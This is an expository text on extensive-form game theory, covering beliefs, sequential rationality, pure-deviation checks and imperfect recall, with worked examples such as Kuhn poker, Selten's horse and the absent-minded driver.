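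Kuhn poker provides an example. Each player puts 1 into the pot and can bet 1 more. Suppose that player 1 holds the queen and checks with probability q, and that after a check player 2 always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three. If player 1 checks and player 2 bets, the history in which player 2 has the king has probability 1/6 × q × 1, and the one with the jack has probability 1/6 × q × 1/3. The conditional probability of the king is 3/4 for every positive q. Calling the bet loses 2 against the king and wins 2 against the jack, so it is worth

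3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1,

which is exactly what player 1 loses by folding.

If player 1 always bets with the queen, then q = 0 and play never reaches this information set. If player 1 checked by mistake, 3/4 would still be the sensible belief, because it depends only on the deal and on player 2's strategy. In the entry game, however, player 2's information set is unreached because of what player 1 does, and player 1's probabilities do not cancel out of the belief.

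Researchers who write game-playing algorithms often use a related quantity that behaves differently at such sets. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) distinguishes an action's Q-value, its expected payoff given that play has reached the information set, from its counterfactual value. The counterfactual value at each history is the Q-value multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play there, and the value at an information set is the sum of these. The paper studies two-player zero-sum games, but the definitions also make sense in the entry game. With player 1's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the counterfactual value of l is 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1 and that of r is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9. These are half the believed utilities, since entry has probability 0.5, and they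 rank the replies in the same order. If player 1 always stays out, F, l and r all have a counterfactual value of zero, so comparing these values gives player 2 no reason to avoid F, whereas believed utility still ranks F last.

### Past moves in μ, future moves in σ

In an assessment (σ, μ), σ gives the players' beliefs before the game starts and their beliefs about what will follow any given history, while μ gives their beliefs about what has already happened (Bonanno, 2010, *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*).

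Bonanno illustrates this with a four-player game. Player 1 can end the game at once by choosing s, and does so under the strategy profile σ, so player 3 initially expects never to move. If player 1 chooses a instead, player 2 picks c or d, and player 3, who knows about a but not about player 2's choice, picks e or f. In some branches player 4 then moves. Under μ, player 3 believes that c and d each have probability 1/2. To value f, player 3 also needs to know what player 4 would do after c and f and after d and f, which are in different information sets of player 4. The profile σ specifies both choices, so player 3 expects f to lead to one of two particular outcomes with equal probability.

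In this example, σ has player 2 choose c with probability 1/3, but player 3's belief about the past gives c a probability of 1/2. Bonanno concludes that, because σ and μ have separate roles, a theory has to impose some compatibility between them.

For player 3, σ₃ is a plan of action and the rest of the strategy profile σ is a forecast of what the other players will do. Bonanno prefers to read all of σ as belief, so that a probability of 1/3 on c represents other players' uncertainty about what player 2 will do rather than a decision by player 2 to randomize.

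If player 3 moves at an information set that σ does not reach, someone must have departed from σ. Player 3 revises beliefs about past moves accordingly, but still relies on σ to predict future ones. Milchtaich notes that sequential rationality implicitly assumes that the player who moves expects no further departures from the original strategies.

### Watson's alternative: beliefs about whole plans

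Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) replaces the pair (σ, μ) at each information set with an appraisal, a single probability distribution over complete strategy profiles, including chance's moves. The appraisal must give total probability 1 to the profiles that lead to the information set, and the player's own strategy must be independent of everyone else's under this distribution. Each player also has an appraisal at the start of the game and updates it from one of their information sets to the next.

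The entry game has nine pure strategy profiles, and six of them reach player 2's information set. If player 2 assigns probability p to A and plans r, the appraisal gives probability p to (A, r) and 1 − p to (B, r). Player 2's expected payoff is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p, which is the believed utility of r. Believed utility needs no separate formula because every profile with positive probability already reaches the information set. Watson shows that any assessment has an equivalent appraisal system, so replacing assessments with appraisals loses no generality.

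Watson prefers appraisals for several reasons. They simplify both the expression for a player's payoff from an information set onwards and the conditions on how beliefs should change. They also let a theorist state directly that a player regards two parts of the strategy profile as independent, whereas with assessments the theorist would have to reconstruct this from the actions along each path. The most substantial reason is that assessments rely on σ after a surprise, and so assume that what a player has observed about past moves does not affect how that player expects others to behave later. Watson would rather begin with a description of beliefs that leaves this open, and then argue for whatever restrictions seem right.

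A longer version of the entry game shows the difference. Suppose that after r, player 1 can start a price war that reduces player 2's payoff to 0. Under σ, player 1 stays out and, if entry happens anyway, does not start a war. In an assessment, r is still worth 3 − 2p to player 2, because σ rules out the war. But player 1 has departed from σ by entering, so player 2 might doubt the rest of the plan. An appraisal could give the war a probability of 1/2 whichever route player 1 took, reducing the value of r to (3 − 2p)/2. Player 2 would then prefer l whenever p is above 1/6, instead of above 1/2.

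The extra freedom makes appraisals larger objects. In Kuhn poker every information set contains two histories, one for each card the opponent might hold, so one number is enough to specify μ there. An appraisal at the same set is a distribution over the deals and the opponent's 64 pure strategies, together with the player's own plan. That is a lot of detail for a theory that assumes, as sequential equilibrium does, that players expect future play to follow σ.

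## Sequential rationality: a best response at every information set

Believed utility gives every plan a value at every information set, including sets that nobody expects play to reach. Sequential rationality requires each player's plan to have the highest value available at each of that player's information sets.

### The condition

An assessment (σ, μ) is sequentially rational if, for every player i, every information set I at which i moves, and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

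U^B(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I) ≤ U^B(σ, μ | I).

The same strategy σᵢ appears on the right-hand side at all of player i's information sets, so it must be optimal at each of them, although the belief may differ from one set to the next. Osborne and Rubinstein state the condition in terms of lotteries. From I onwards, σ generates a lottery over terminal histories, and player i must like it at least as much as the lottery that any σ′ᵢ would generate.

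The alternative σ′ᵢ can differ from σᵢ anywhere, but only differences at I or later can affect believed utility at I. This utility depends on the probabilities P(z | h), which involve only actions at h or later. Player i is therefore choosing actions at I and at any of i's own information sets that may follow.

In the redrawn entry game, player 1 first chooses between Out and In and then picks a route. Suppose player 2 replies with l, and player 1 plans Out, with B as the route if play gets that far. Changing only Out to In would lower player 1's payoff from 2 to 1. Changing both Out to In and B to A would raise it to 4, and the condition at the root allows both changes at once. At ⟨In⟩, player 1 has already made the first decision, so only the choice of route affects the comparison.

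Perfect recall makes it simple to define when one of a player's information sets comes after another. If player i can pass through I and then move at I′, every history in I′ passes through I, because all histories in I′ share the same record of i's moves.

When player i deviates, the other players' strategies, σ₋ᵢ, stay fixed, but their actions may change, because a player who sees the deviation responds with whatever σ prescribes after it. The belief at I also stays fixed, because it concerns moves made before I, which player i cannot alter from I onwards.

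Sequential rationality is a property of the pair (σ, μ). A strategy profile may be sequentially rational with one belief system but not another, and some profiles are not sequentially rational with any. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequentially rational assessment because, as Osborne notes, every such game has a sequential equilibrium. Checking an assessment takes less work than the definition suggests, since it is enough to compare σᵢ with pure strategies and, under suitable beliefs, with changes to one move at a time.

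### Why plans matter where play does not go

A strategy is a plan for every contingency, and players decide what to do partly by working out what would happen if they did something else. Whether player 1 should enter the market depends on how player 2 would reply, even if player 1 stays out and player 2 never has to reply.

Osborne and Rubinstein therefore interpret a strategy's instructions for histories it rules out as beliefs about what would happen if those histories occurred. They argue that these beliefs should be consistent with rationality. On this reading, the F in (Out, F) is player 1's belief that player 2 would fight, which is a strange belief to hold about a rational opponent who loses by fighting.

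Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out such beliefs, because expected utility gives unreached information sets a weight of zero. Sequential rationality removes the weights and requires a best response at each set separately.

This does not rule out all threats. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a monopolist that faces possible entrants one at a time, each of whom has seen all the earlier moves. In each round the monopolist gets a payoff a > 1 if the entrant stays out. It gets 0 if it accepts entry and −1 if it fights. The entrants think there may be a small chance, say 1/10, that the monopolist is of a strong type that prefers fighting to accepting entry. An entrant gets 0 from staying out and, in a numerical example, 1/2 if the monopolist accepts entry and −1/2 if it fights.

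With only one entrant, an ordinary monopolist would accept entry, so a threat to fight is empty. Suppose instead that five entrants remain, including one that has just come in, and that nobody has entered before. If an ordinary monopolist accepts this entry, the other four conclude that it is not strong and enter too, and it gets 0 from then on. If it fights, it loses 1 immediately, but the next entrant stays out, which is worth a. The last three rounds are worth 0 in expectation, so fighting is worth a − 1, which is positive. The entrant foresees this and stays out, so the monopolist never has to fight. Fighting would still be its best response if the entrant came in, so this threat, unlike F, is sequentially rational.

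### The entry game solved

Player 2's believed utilities, calculated earlier, show that F is never a best reply, whatever the belief p on ⟨A⟩, so no assessment that gives F positive probability is sequentially rational.

Player 2 must play r if p is below 1/2 and l if p is above 1/2, and may mix the two at p = 1/2. Let q be the probability of l, so that r has probability 1 − q. At the root, player 1 compares

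Out, worth 2,

A, worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q,

B, worth q.

B is always worse than A. A is better than Out if q is above 1/3 and worse if q is below 1/3. Combining the two players' conditions gives every sequentially rational assessment of the game.

| Player 2's belief p | Probability q of l | Player 1's choice |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0 | Out |
| 1/2 | below 1/3 | Out |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | Out, A or any mixture of them |
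| 1/2 | above 1/3 | A |
| above 1/2 | 1 | A |

Some of these assessments contain beliefs that contradict player 1's strategy. If player 1 chooses A with positive probability and never chooses B, player 2 should be certain after entry that the route was A. Bayes' rule therefore requires p = 1, which makes l the only acceptable reply and A the only acceptable choice for player 1. Three kinds of solution remain:

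- (A, l), with p = 1;
- (Out, r), with any p up to 1/2;
- Out, with player 2 mixing l and r and giving l a probability of at most 1/3, with p = 1/2.

Sequential rationality removes every Nash equilibrium that involves F. It leaves Out standing, however, and so does not settle whether player 1 enters.

The gift game in Slantchev's notes is simpler, because player 2 does better by accepting the gift, whichever book is inside. Player 2 must therefore accept under any belief, and player 1, who gains from an accepted gift, offers whichever book chance has picked. The equilibrium in which player 1 never offers a book is therefore not sequentially rational.

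### Selten's horse

In the entry game, the bad reply is at an information set with two histories. Selten's horse, a three-player game Selten published in 1975, has a bad move at an information set with only one history. Subgame perfection does not rule out this move either.

Player 1 chooses D or C. After C, player 2 sees that choice and chooses d or c. Choosing c ends the game with a payoff of 1 for everyone. Player 3 moves after D, or after C followed by d, and chooses L or R without knowing which has happened. Osborne and Rubinstein give these payoffs, in the order of players 1, 2 and 3.

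| History when player 3 moves | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨D⟩ | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ⟨C, d⟩ | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Player 2's information set is {⟨C⟩}, so player 2 knows the position. But no subgame starts there, because player 3 cannot distinguish ⟨C, d⟩, which follows ⟨C⟩, from ⟨D⟩, which does not. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) point out in *Taming selten's horse with impulse response* that the game has no proper subgames. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect.

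The Nash equilibria form two families. In one, player 1 plays D, player 3 plays L, and player 2 plans to play c with some probability s of at least 1/3. The payoffs are (3, 3, 2). Player 2 never moves, but the plan matters because it discourages player 1 from switching to C, which would yield

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 4 = 4 − 3s.

This is no more than the 3 that player 1 gets from D only if s is at least 1/3.

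Sequential rationality requires player 2's plan to be a best response at {⟨C⟩}, where only one belief is possible. Since player 3 plays L, player 2 gets 1 from c and 4 from d. The plan's believed utility is therefore 4 − 3s, which is highest at s = 0. Every equilibrium in this family has s ≥ 1/3, so none is sequentially rational under any beliefs.

Neugebauer and colleagues recount the same objection from Selten's original discussion. If player 2 has to move, player 1 has evidently not played D as expected. If player 2 still expects player 3 to play L, the sensible choice is d, with a payoff of 4, rather than c, with a payoff of 1.

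Replacing c with d in player 2's plan doesn't repair the equilibrium. Player 1 would then prefer C, which yields a payoff of 4, to D, which yields 3. Player 3 would conclude that the history was ⟨C, d⟩ and switch to R, which yields 1 instead of 0. Player 2 would then get 0 from d.

In the other family, players 1 and 2 play C and c, so everyone gets 1, and player 3 plans to play R with probability y of at least 3/4. Player 2 would get 4(1 − y) from switching to d, which is at most 1. Player 1 would get 3(1 − y) from switching to D, which is at most 3/4.

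The unreached information set is now player 3's, and it contains two histories, so the belief matters. If player 3 gives ⟨D⟩ probability x, then

L is worth 2x + 0 × (1 − x) = 2x,

R is worth 0 × x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 − x.

R is a best response if x is at most 1/3, which means player 3 considers ⟨C, d⟩ at least twice as likely as ⟨D⟩. If x is below 1/3, player 3 must play R for certain. If x = 1/3, both actions have the same believed utility, and player 3 can play R with any probability from 3/4 to 1. If x is above 1/3, player 3 must play L, and player 2 would then switch to d. Every equilibrium in this family therefore satisfies sequential rationality with a suitable belief, and x = 1/3 works for all of them.

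Sequential rationality thus rules out equilibria with payoffs (3, 3, 2) and keeps equilibria in which everyone gets 1. Neugebauer and colleagues tested how people play the game in experiments with 378 participants, who chose in each period how often to take each action over 100 automated plays. When the same three people stayed together throughout, 73% of plays ended with D and L, the outcome of the equilibria that are ruled out, and 10% ended with C and c. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups between periods, about 37% to 41% of plays still ended with D and L, and about 16% to 17% ended with C and c.

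These results count against the surviving equilibria as predictions, but they do not support c as a plan for player 2. The most common choice in that role, made in about 38% of cases, was to play d every time. Groups often reached the outcome of the rejected equilibrium without the plan that is supposed to sustain it. Repeated play with the same partners, which is unavailable to players who meet only once, may also have helped participants coordinate on a high-paying outcome.

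### How sequential rationality relates to Nash equilibrium

Sequential rationality does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because a player can respond optimally to a false belief. Suppose that in Selten's horse the players choose C, d and L, and player 3 is certain that the history is ⟨D⟩. Players 1 and 2 each get 4 and would get less by switching, and player 3 expects 2 from L and 0 from R, so the assessment is sequentially rational. But play reaches ⟨C, d⟩, where player 3 gets 0 from L and would get 1 from R, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

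Bayes' rule excludes this case. If (σ, μ) is sequentially rational and μ(h | I) = P(h)/P(I) at every reached information set, then σ is a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, take any player i and call an information set of i a first set if i has not moved before it. Perfect recall ensures that this is true either of all the histories in a set or of none. Every path through the tree meets exactly one of i's first sets, or else i never moves on it. Player i's expected utility can therefore be split up as

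Uᵢ(σ) = Σ P(I) U^B(σ, μ | I) + c, over all first sets I of player i,

where c collects the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, from paths on which i never moves. At a reached first set, Bayes' rule gives P(h) = P(I) μ(h | I), so adding up P(h) Uᵢ(σ | h) over the histories in I gives P(I) U^B(σ, μ | I). An unreached first set contributes zero.

Suppose player i switches to another strategy σ′ᵢ. The probabilities P(h) and P(I) at first sets stay the same because i has not acted before reaching them. The beliefs at reached first sets therefore still agree with Bayes' rule, and the formula applies to the new profile with the same weights P(I). The term c also stays the same because i never acts on the paths it covers. Only the believed utilities can change, and none of them can rise because σ is sequentially rational. So Uᵢ cannot rise either. This holds for every player and every alternative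 strategy, so σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses sequential rationality only at reached information sets, where a Nash equilibrium with Bayesian beliefs already satisfies it. Slantchev observes that a Nash equilibrium that reaches every information set therefore needs no further test. In the entry game, (A, l) is such an equilibrium.

The converse is false. In the entry game, (Out, F) is a Nash equilibrium but is not sequentially rational for any p. In Selten's horse, the equilibria with D and L are not sequentially rational either, although the player whose plan is not a best response at their information set knows the history exactly.

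Osborne calls an assessment a weak sequential equilibrium if it is sequentially rational and its beliefs follow Bayes' rule at reached information sets. The word "weak" refers to the beliefs, which can be anything at unreached sets. Bonanno points out that, as a result, the strategies in a weak sequential equilibrium may not even be subgame perfect.

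## Why only pure deviations need to be checked

Sequential rationality compares a player's strategy with every alternative behaviour strategy, of which there are infinitely many. Even player 2 in the entry game, who has only three replies, can mix them in any proportions. But it is enough to check the finitely many pure plans, because if none of them raises a player's believed utility at an information set, no randomised plan does either.

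### Averages at one information set

Believed utility at I is a weighted average of the action values U^B(σ, μ | I, a). If player i changes strategy at I and nowhere else, from σᵢ to σ′ᵢ, these values stay the same and only the weights change:

U^B(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I) = Σ σ′(a | I) U^B(σ, μ | I, a), over all actions a at I.

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mixture beats the best single action. If some mixture improves on σᵢ, the best action improves on σᵢ by at least as much.

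In the entry game, an even mixture of l and r is worth

1/2 × (1 + 2p) + 1/2 × (3 − 2p) = 2

whatever player 2 believes. The better of l and r is worth 2 + |2p − 1|, so tossing a coin costs player 2 the amount |2p − 1|. That is 0.5 at p = 3/4 and nothing at p = 1/2.

Player 2's possible replies form a triangle with F, l and r at its corners and the mixtures in between. Believed utility is linear on this triangle, so it has a maximum at a corner. When two corners tie for the maximum, as l and r do at p = 1/2, every point on the edge between them is also a maximum.

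### Which actions a player may mix

The same averaging gives a simple test of a strategy that randomises. Suppose a₁ is worth more than a₂ at I, but player i plays a₂ with positive probability. Moving a small probability ε from a₂ to a₁ raises believed utility by

ε × [U^B(σ, μ | I, a₁) − U^B(σ, μ | I, a₂)].

For example, if p = 3/4, then l is worth 2.5 and r is worth 1.5. Mixing them evenly gives player 2 a utility of 2, and moving 0.1 of probability from r to l raises this to 2.1.

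A player who is already doing as well as possible at I therefore plays only actions that attain the maximum. Graf and colleagues express this as two conditions on every action a at every information set I:

- if σ(a | I) > 0, then U^B(σ, μ | I, a) = U^B(σ, μ | I);
- if σ(a | I) = 0, then U^B(σ, μ | I, a) ≤ U^B(σ, μ | I).

This is the support condition, named after the support of a strategy at I, the set of actions it plays there with positive probability. Graf and colleagues prove that an assessment satisfies it exactly when it is locally sequentially rational, meaning that no player can gain at an information set by changing the action there alone. The shifting argument proves one direction. For the other, the believed utility of any new mixture at I is an average of the believed utilities of its actions. Each of these is at most U^B(σ, μ | I), so the average is too.

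The two conditions can also be written without cases. Let D(a) = U^B(σ, μ | I, a) − U^B(σ, μ | I), the value of action a minus the value of the strategy. The conditions are then D(a) ≤ 0 and σ(a | I) × D(a) = 0 for every action a. The second condition means that D(a) is zero for every action the player plays with positive probability.

In the entry game, the support condition lets player 2 mix l and r only when p = 1/2, but it doesn't determine the proportions of the mixture.

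### Plans that cover several moves

Many deviations involve more than one information set, and believed utility is then no longer linear in the action probabilities. In the redrawn entry game, let player 2 reply with l, and let player 1 choose In with probability x and then A with probability y. Out is worth 2, A is worth 4 and B is worth 1, so at the root player 1 expects

2(1 − x) + x[4y + (1 − y)] = 2 − x + 3xy.

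Because the payoff contains the product xy, averaging two strategies' probabilities does not average their payoffs. The payoff is 2 at x = y = 0 and 4 at x = y = 1, but at x = y = 1/2 it is 2.25 rather than the average, 3.

The averaging argument still works if we treat a behaviour strategy as a lottery over complete pure plans. Let s be a pure plan for player i from I onwards, which names an action s(I′) at I itself and at each of i's later information sets I′. Its weight under σ′ᵢ is

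w(s) = Π σ′(s(I′) | I′), over I and all these later sets I′.

If player 1 chooses In with probability 1/2 and A with probability 3/4, the four plans have these weights and payoffs.

| Pure plan | Weight | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out, A | 3/8 | 2 |
| Out, B | 1/8 | 2 |
| In, A | 3/8 | 4 |
| In, B | 1/8 | 1 |

The weighted average is 2.625, which matches the value of 2 − x + 3xy. The best pure plan, In followed by A, yields 4.

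For any game with perfect recall, the general formula is

U^B(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I) = Σ w(s) U^B(s, σ₋ᵢ, μ | I), over all pure plans s.

To prove it, take a history h in I and a terminal history z that continues h. The probability P(z | h) under σ′ᵢ is a product with one factor for each move after h. Player i's plan affects the factors for player i's own moves, but not those for moves by chance or the other players. Perfect recall ensures that the path meets each of i's information sets at most once, so each of i's factors comes from a different set.

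The plans that would keep to this path agree at the sets on the path and take every possible combination of actions elsewhere. When we add up the weights of these plans, the probabilities of these combinations sum to 1, which leaves the product of player i's own factors. The lottery over plans therefore gives z the same probability as σ′ᵢ does, starting from any h in I. Multiplying by μ(h | I) and uᵢ(z) and summing over h and z gives the formula.

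So the believed utility of any behaviour strategy is an average of the believed utilities of pure plans, and at least one of those plans does at least as well as the average. A player who draws a complete plan by a single lottery can't do better than the best pure plan either, since the lottery's value is also an average of these utilities.

This conversion is one half of Kuhn's theorem, the equivalence between behaviour strategies and mixed strategies. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that turning a behaviour strategy into a mixed one requires only that no information set contain both a history and a continuation of that history, which is a weaker condition than perfect recall. For the reverse conversion, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

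### How much work this saves

In Kuhn poker, each player has a continuum of possible deviations, but the number of pure plans to check is small. When player 1 first acts with a given card, there are two actions now and two at a possible later decision, which makes four plans. At the later decision there are two. Player 2 moves only once in a hand and has two plans at each of six information sets. For the whole assessment, this comes to

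3 × (4 + 2) + 6 × 2 = 30

plans. Comparing their values with the values of the players' strategies settles whether the assessment is sequentially rational. It also gives the most that a player could gain at each information set, because the best pure plan is the best plan of any kind.

The list of pure plans is finite but can be very long. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pure plans. Under suitable beliefs, checking one action at a time avoids this growth.

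### What the cited source establishes

Konicki and colleagues state in one sentence that checking pure deviations is sufficient, and cite *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* by Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020). Morrill and colleagues assume the restriction to pure deviations and don't prove it. They define sequential rationality using external deviations, in which a player discards the original strategy and follows one fixed pure strategy. They also cite Kuhn for the equivalence of mixed and behaviour strategies, which provides the missing step. The claim is correct, but Kuhn's theorem is a better reference for it.

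The paper's own results concern correlated play, where a mediator draws a profile of pure strategies at random and recommends to each player their part of it. In that setting, checking only fixed pure deviations can miss profitable changes. In one example, player 1 privately chooses normal or upgraded seats for two people, at no extra cost, and then each person chooses between events X and Y. With normal seats, player 1 gets 2 if both go to Y, 1 if both go to X, and 0 if they go to different events. Upgraded seats add 1 only if both go to the same event.

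The mediator recommends normal seats and tosses a coin to send both people to X or both to Y, so player 1 expects 1.5. A fixed strategy names an event in advance, so player 1 meets the partner only half the time. The best fixed strategy, upgraded seats and Y, is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. But player 1 could upgrade the seats and still follow the recommendation about the event, which is worth 2.5.

Sequential rationality avoids this problem because it compares strategies within an assessment, where players randomise independently. Player 1's coin tosses therefore carry no information about what player 2 will do.

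Morrill and colleagues also corrected an error in the version that Konicki and colleagues cite. That version claimed that a class of deviations that change play along a single path could do everything external deviations could. A counterexample from Revan MacQueen shows why whole plans matter. Player 1 can choose L and get 1, or choose R, after which player 2 publicly chooses L or R with equal probability. Player 1 then moves again and gets −2 from L or 2 from R, whatever player 2 chose.

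Suppose player 1 plans L at all three information sets, which is worth 1. Changing only the first move gives −2, and also changing one of the two later moves gives an average of 0. Only changing all three moves is profitable, giving 2. A check at the root must therefore include plans that specify what player 1 would do after each of player 2's moves.

### Why equilibria may still need randomisation

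Checking pure deviations is enough to test a strategy, but in some games only a mixed strategy passes. An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein illustrates this with a card game. Player 1 receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and player 2 doesn't see it. Player 1 can announce a low card and pay 1 to player 2, or claim a high card. If player 1 claims a high card, player 2 can concede and pay 1 to player 1, or insist on seeing the card. If player 2 insists, player 2 pays 4 when the card is high and player 1 pays 4 when it is low.

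With a high card, player 1 always claims it, because this gains at least 1 and announcing a low card loses 1. The question is whether to bluff with a low card. No pure answer is stable:

- If player 1 always bluffs, the claim tells player 2 nothing. Insisting is worth 0 on average and conceding is worth −1, so player 2 insists. But then player 1 loses 4 by bluffing and should stop.
- If player 1 never bluffs, a claim proves that the card is high, so player 2 concedes. But then a bluff would gain 1.

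Let player 1 bluff with probability b instead. After a claim, the high card has probability 1/(1 + b) by Bayes' rule, so insisting is worth 4(b − 1)/(1 + b) to player 2. This equals the −1 from conceding when b = 3/5. If player 2 concedes with probability c, a bluff is worth c − 4(1 − c) = 5c − 4 to player 1. This equals the −1 from announcing a low card when c = 3/5.

In equilibrium, player 1 bluffs three times in five and player 2 concedes three times in five. Checking this takes only a few comparisons. Player 2 gets −1 from either response, player 1 gets −1 from either action with a low card, and claiming with a high card is worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 4 = 2.2. Since no pure deviation raises either player's expected payoff, no mixed deviation can.

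Each player's probabilities matter because they affect the other player's incentives. Player 1 would do just as well by always bluffing if player 2 continued to concede three times in five, but player 2 would then have a reason to change strategy.

This indifference makes it hard to say why anyone would choose exactly 3/5, and Osborne and Rubinstein disagree about it in their book. Rubinstein thinks deliberate randomisation is an odd description of how people play guessing games. Osborne replies that players are also indifferent between their equilibrium strategy and others in many games where nobody randomises. He finds mixed equilibrium a plausible description of a population that plays the game repeatedly with randomly selected opponents. In the card game, that could mean that three fifths of the people dealt a low card bluff, without any of them randomising.

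### A driver who forgets

The proof for whole plans requires that every path meet each information set at most once. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) examines what happens when this fails. Its best-known example is the absent-minded driver, who must take the second exit from a highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a hotel worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

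Both exits lie in the same information set, so there are only two pure plans. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3. Someone who compared "always continue" only with the other pure plan would wrongly conclude that it was optimal.

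The driver gets home only by continuing once and then exiting. Neither pure plan does this, so no lottery between them does either. A driver who continues with probability c makes that random choice twice and so reaches the hotel with probability c², but the weight on the plan "always continue" in the proof is c.

Adding a few randomised plans to the list would not restore a general test. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2016) proves that, for any finite list of behaviour strategies in this game, there is another that no lottery over the list can reproduce. One can therefore choose payoffs for the three outcomes that make the missing strategy better than everything on the list.

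The driver's beliefs cause trouble too. The optimal plan reaches the two exits with probabilities 1 and 2/3, which scale to beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose that the driver, on reaching an exit, considers a new exit probability p for this exit and any later one. Halpern and Pass's formula for the expected payoff then becomes

1 + 2.4p − 1.8p².

The original plan, p = 1/3, is worth 1.6, but p = 2/3 is worth 1.8. The driver would therefore abandon a plan that was optimal at the start of the trip, despite having learned nothing on the way.

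Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, although the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ. In their approach, the driver decides only what to do at the current exit and takes the behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth

3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two actions have the same expected utility, so the driver has no reason to change the probability of either. Halpern and Pass report that Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced the driver example, replied that it is hard to justify assuming that people cannot change their own future actions. The support condition can therefore hold here, but only under that disputed assumption.

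### Other kinds of forgetting

Absent-mindedness, the driver's confusion between past and present, is one form of imperfect recall. Players can also forget what they did or what they knew, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats these failures as independent of absent-mindedness.

Players who forget in these other ways, but never meet the same information set twice, can still consider only pure strategies. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a single decision-maker without absent-mindedness always has an optimal pure strategy, and that absent-mindedness is what makes randomisation necessary.

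Such players can face another problem. In a game that Halpern and Pass call "match nature", chance moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees this move and can stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. A player who continues forgets the move and then chooses L or R. If chance moved left, L yields 3 and R yields −6; if chance moved right, L yields −2 and R yields 4.

The best plan at the start is to stop after left, and to continue after right and choose R, which is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 4 = 3. But if chance moves left, the player would rather continue and choose L, which gives 3 instead of 2. After right, the best plan still ends with R. The player chooses between L and R at the same information set in both cases, so no single strategy is optimal after both moves. Checking pure plans at each information set correctly detects this conflict, but no strategy passes the check.

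### Players who prepare for the worst

The claim also depends on players valuing uncertain outcomes by their expected payoff, as Osborne and Rubinstein warn. Suppose that player 2 in the entry game has no particular belief about player 1's route and judges each reply by its lowest value over all p from 0 to 1. The value of l is 1 + 2p, which falls to 1 when p = 0, and the value of r is 3 − 2p, which falls to 1 when p = 1. The even mixture is worth 2 for every p, so its lowest value is 2. If player 2 checked only the pure replies, they would accept l and miss the better mixture.

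The reason is that the lowest value of an average can exceed the average of the lowest values. Here l does badly when r does well, so mixing them offsets the bad case of each. Rothe, who studies games in which players may doubt their opponents' rationality, calls this hedging. In one of Rothe's examples, the first option pays 16 in one situation and 0 in the other, while the second option pays 0 and 4. Each option alone guarantees only 0, but an even mixture has an expected payoff of 8 in the first situation and 2 in the second.

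Hedging helps player 2 only if the possible beliefs lie on both sides of 1/2. If player 2 considers every p from 0.6 to 0.9 possible, l is worth at least 2.2, more than the 2 from an even mixture, and is the best reply. A player who hedges may regret the coin toss. Once the coin selects l, the lowest value of that reply is 1 again, and the player would like to toss again.

Sequential rationality avoids these complications because μ gives player 2 a single value of p. At that p, the even mixture is worth 2, and at least one of l and r is worth 2 or more.

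## When checking one move at a time is enough

A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has over a million pure plans, but only 20 ways to change a given pure plan at a single information set. If checking those 20 changes were enough, the work of testing an assessment would grow in proportion to the number of information sets instead of doubling with each new one.

An assessment that passes this smaller test at every information set is locally sequentially rational, the property that the support condition describes. Under the one-shot deviation principle, such an assessment is also sequentially rational if each player's beliefs at different information sets fit together in a certain way.

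### Two reductions

The step to single actions needs a condition on beliefs. The earlier step from randomised plans to pure plans also shortens the list of deviations, but it needs no such condition.

The step to pure plans works for any belief, because the player values all the plans at a given information set using the same belief. But two beliefs are involved in checking a plan that changes one action at I and another at a later set I′. At I, the player values the whole plan using the belief at I, while the single-action test evaluates the change at I′ using the belief at I′. If the two beliefs conflict, an action at I′ can pass the test even though the player would want to change it when looking ahead from I.

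Every sequentially rational assessment is locally sequentially rational, because changing one action is a special case of changing a plan. A profitable change to a single action therefore shows that an assessment is not sequentially rational. If no such change exists, the assessment may still fail to be sequentially rational, since a player might gain by changing several actions together.

The test works in the redrawn entry game. When player 2 replies with l, player 1's plan of Out and then B passes at the root, because switching to In alone doesn't raise player 1's payoff. The plan fails at ⟨In⟩, where changing B to A does raise it, although player 1 would first depart from the plan at the root. Player 1 knows the history at both information sets, so there are no beliefs that could conflict.

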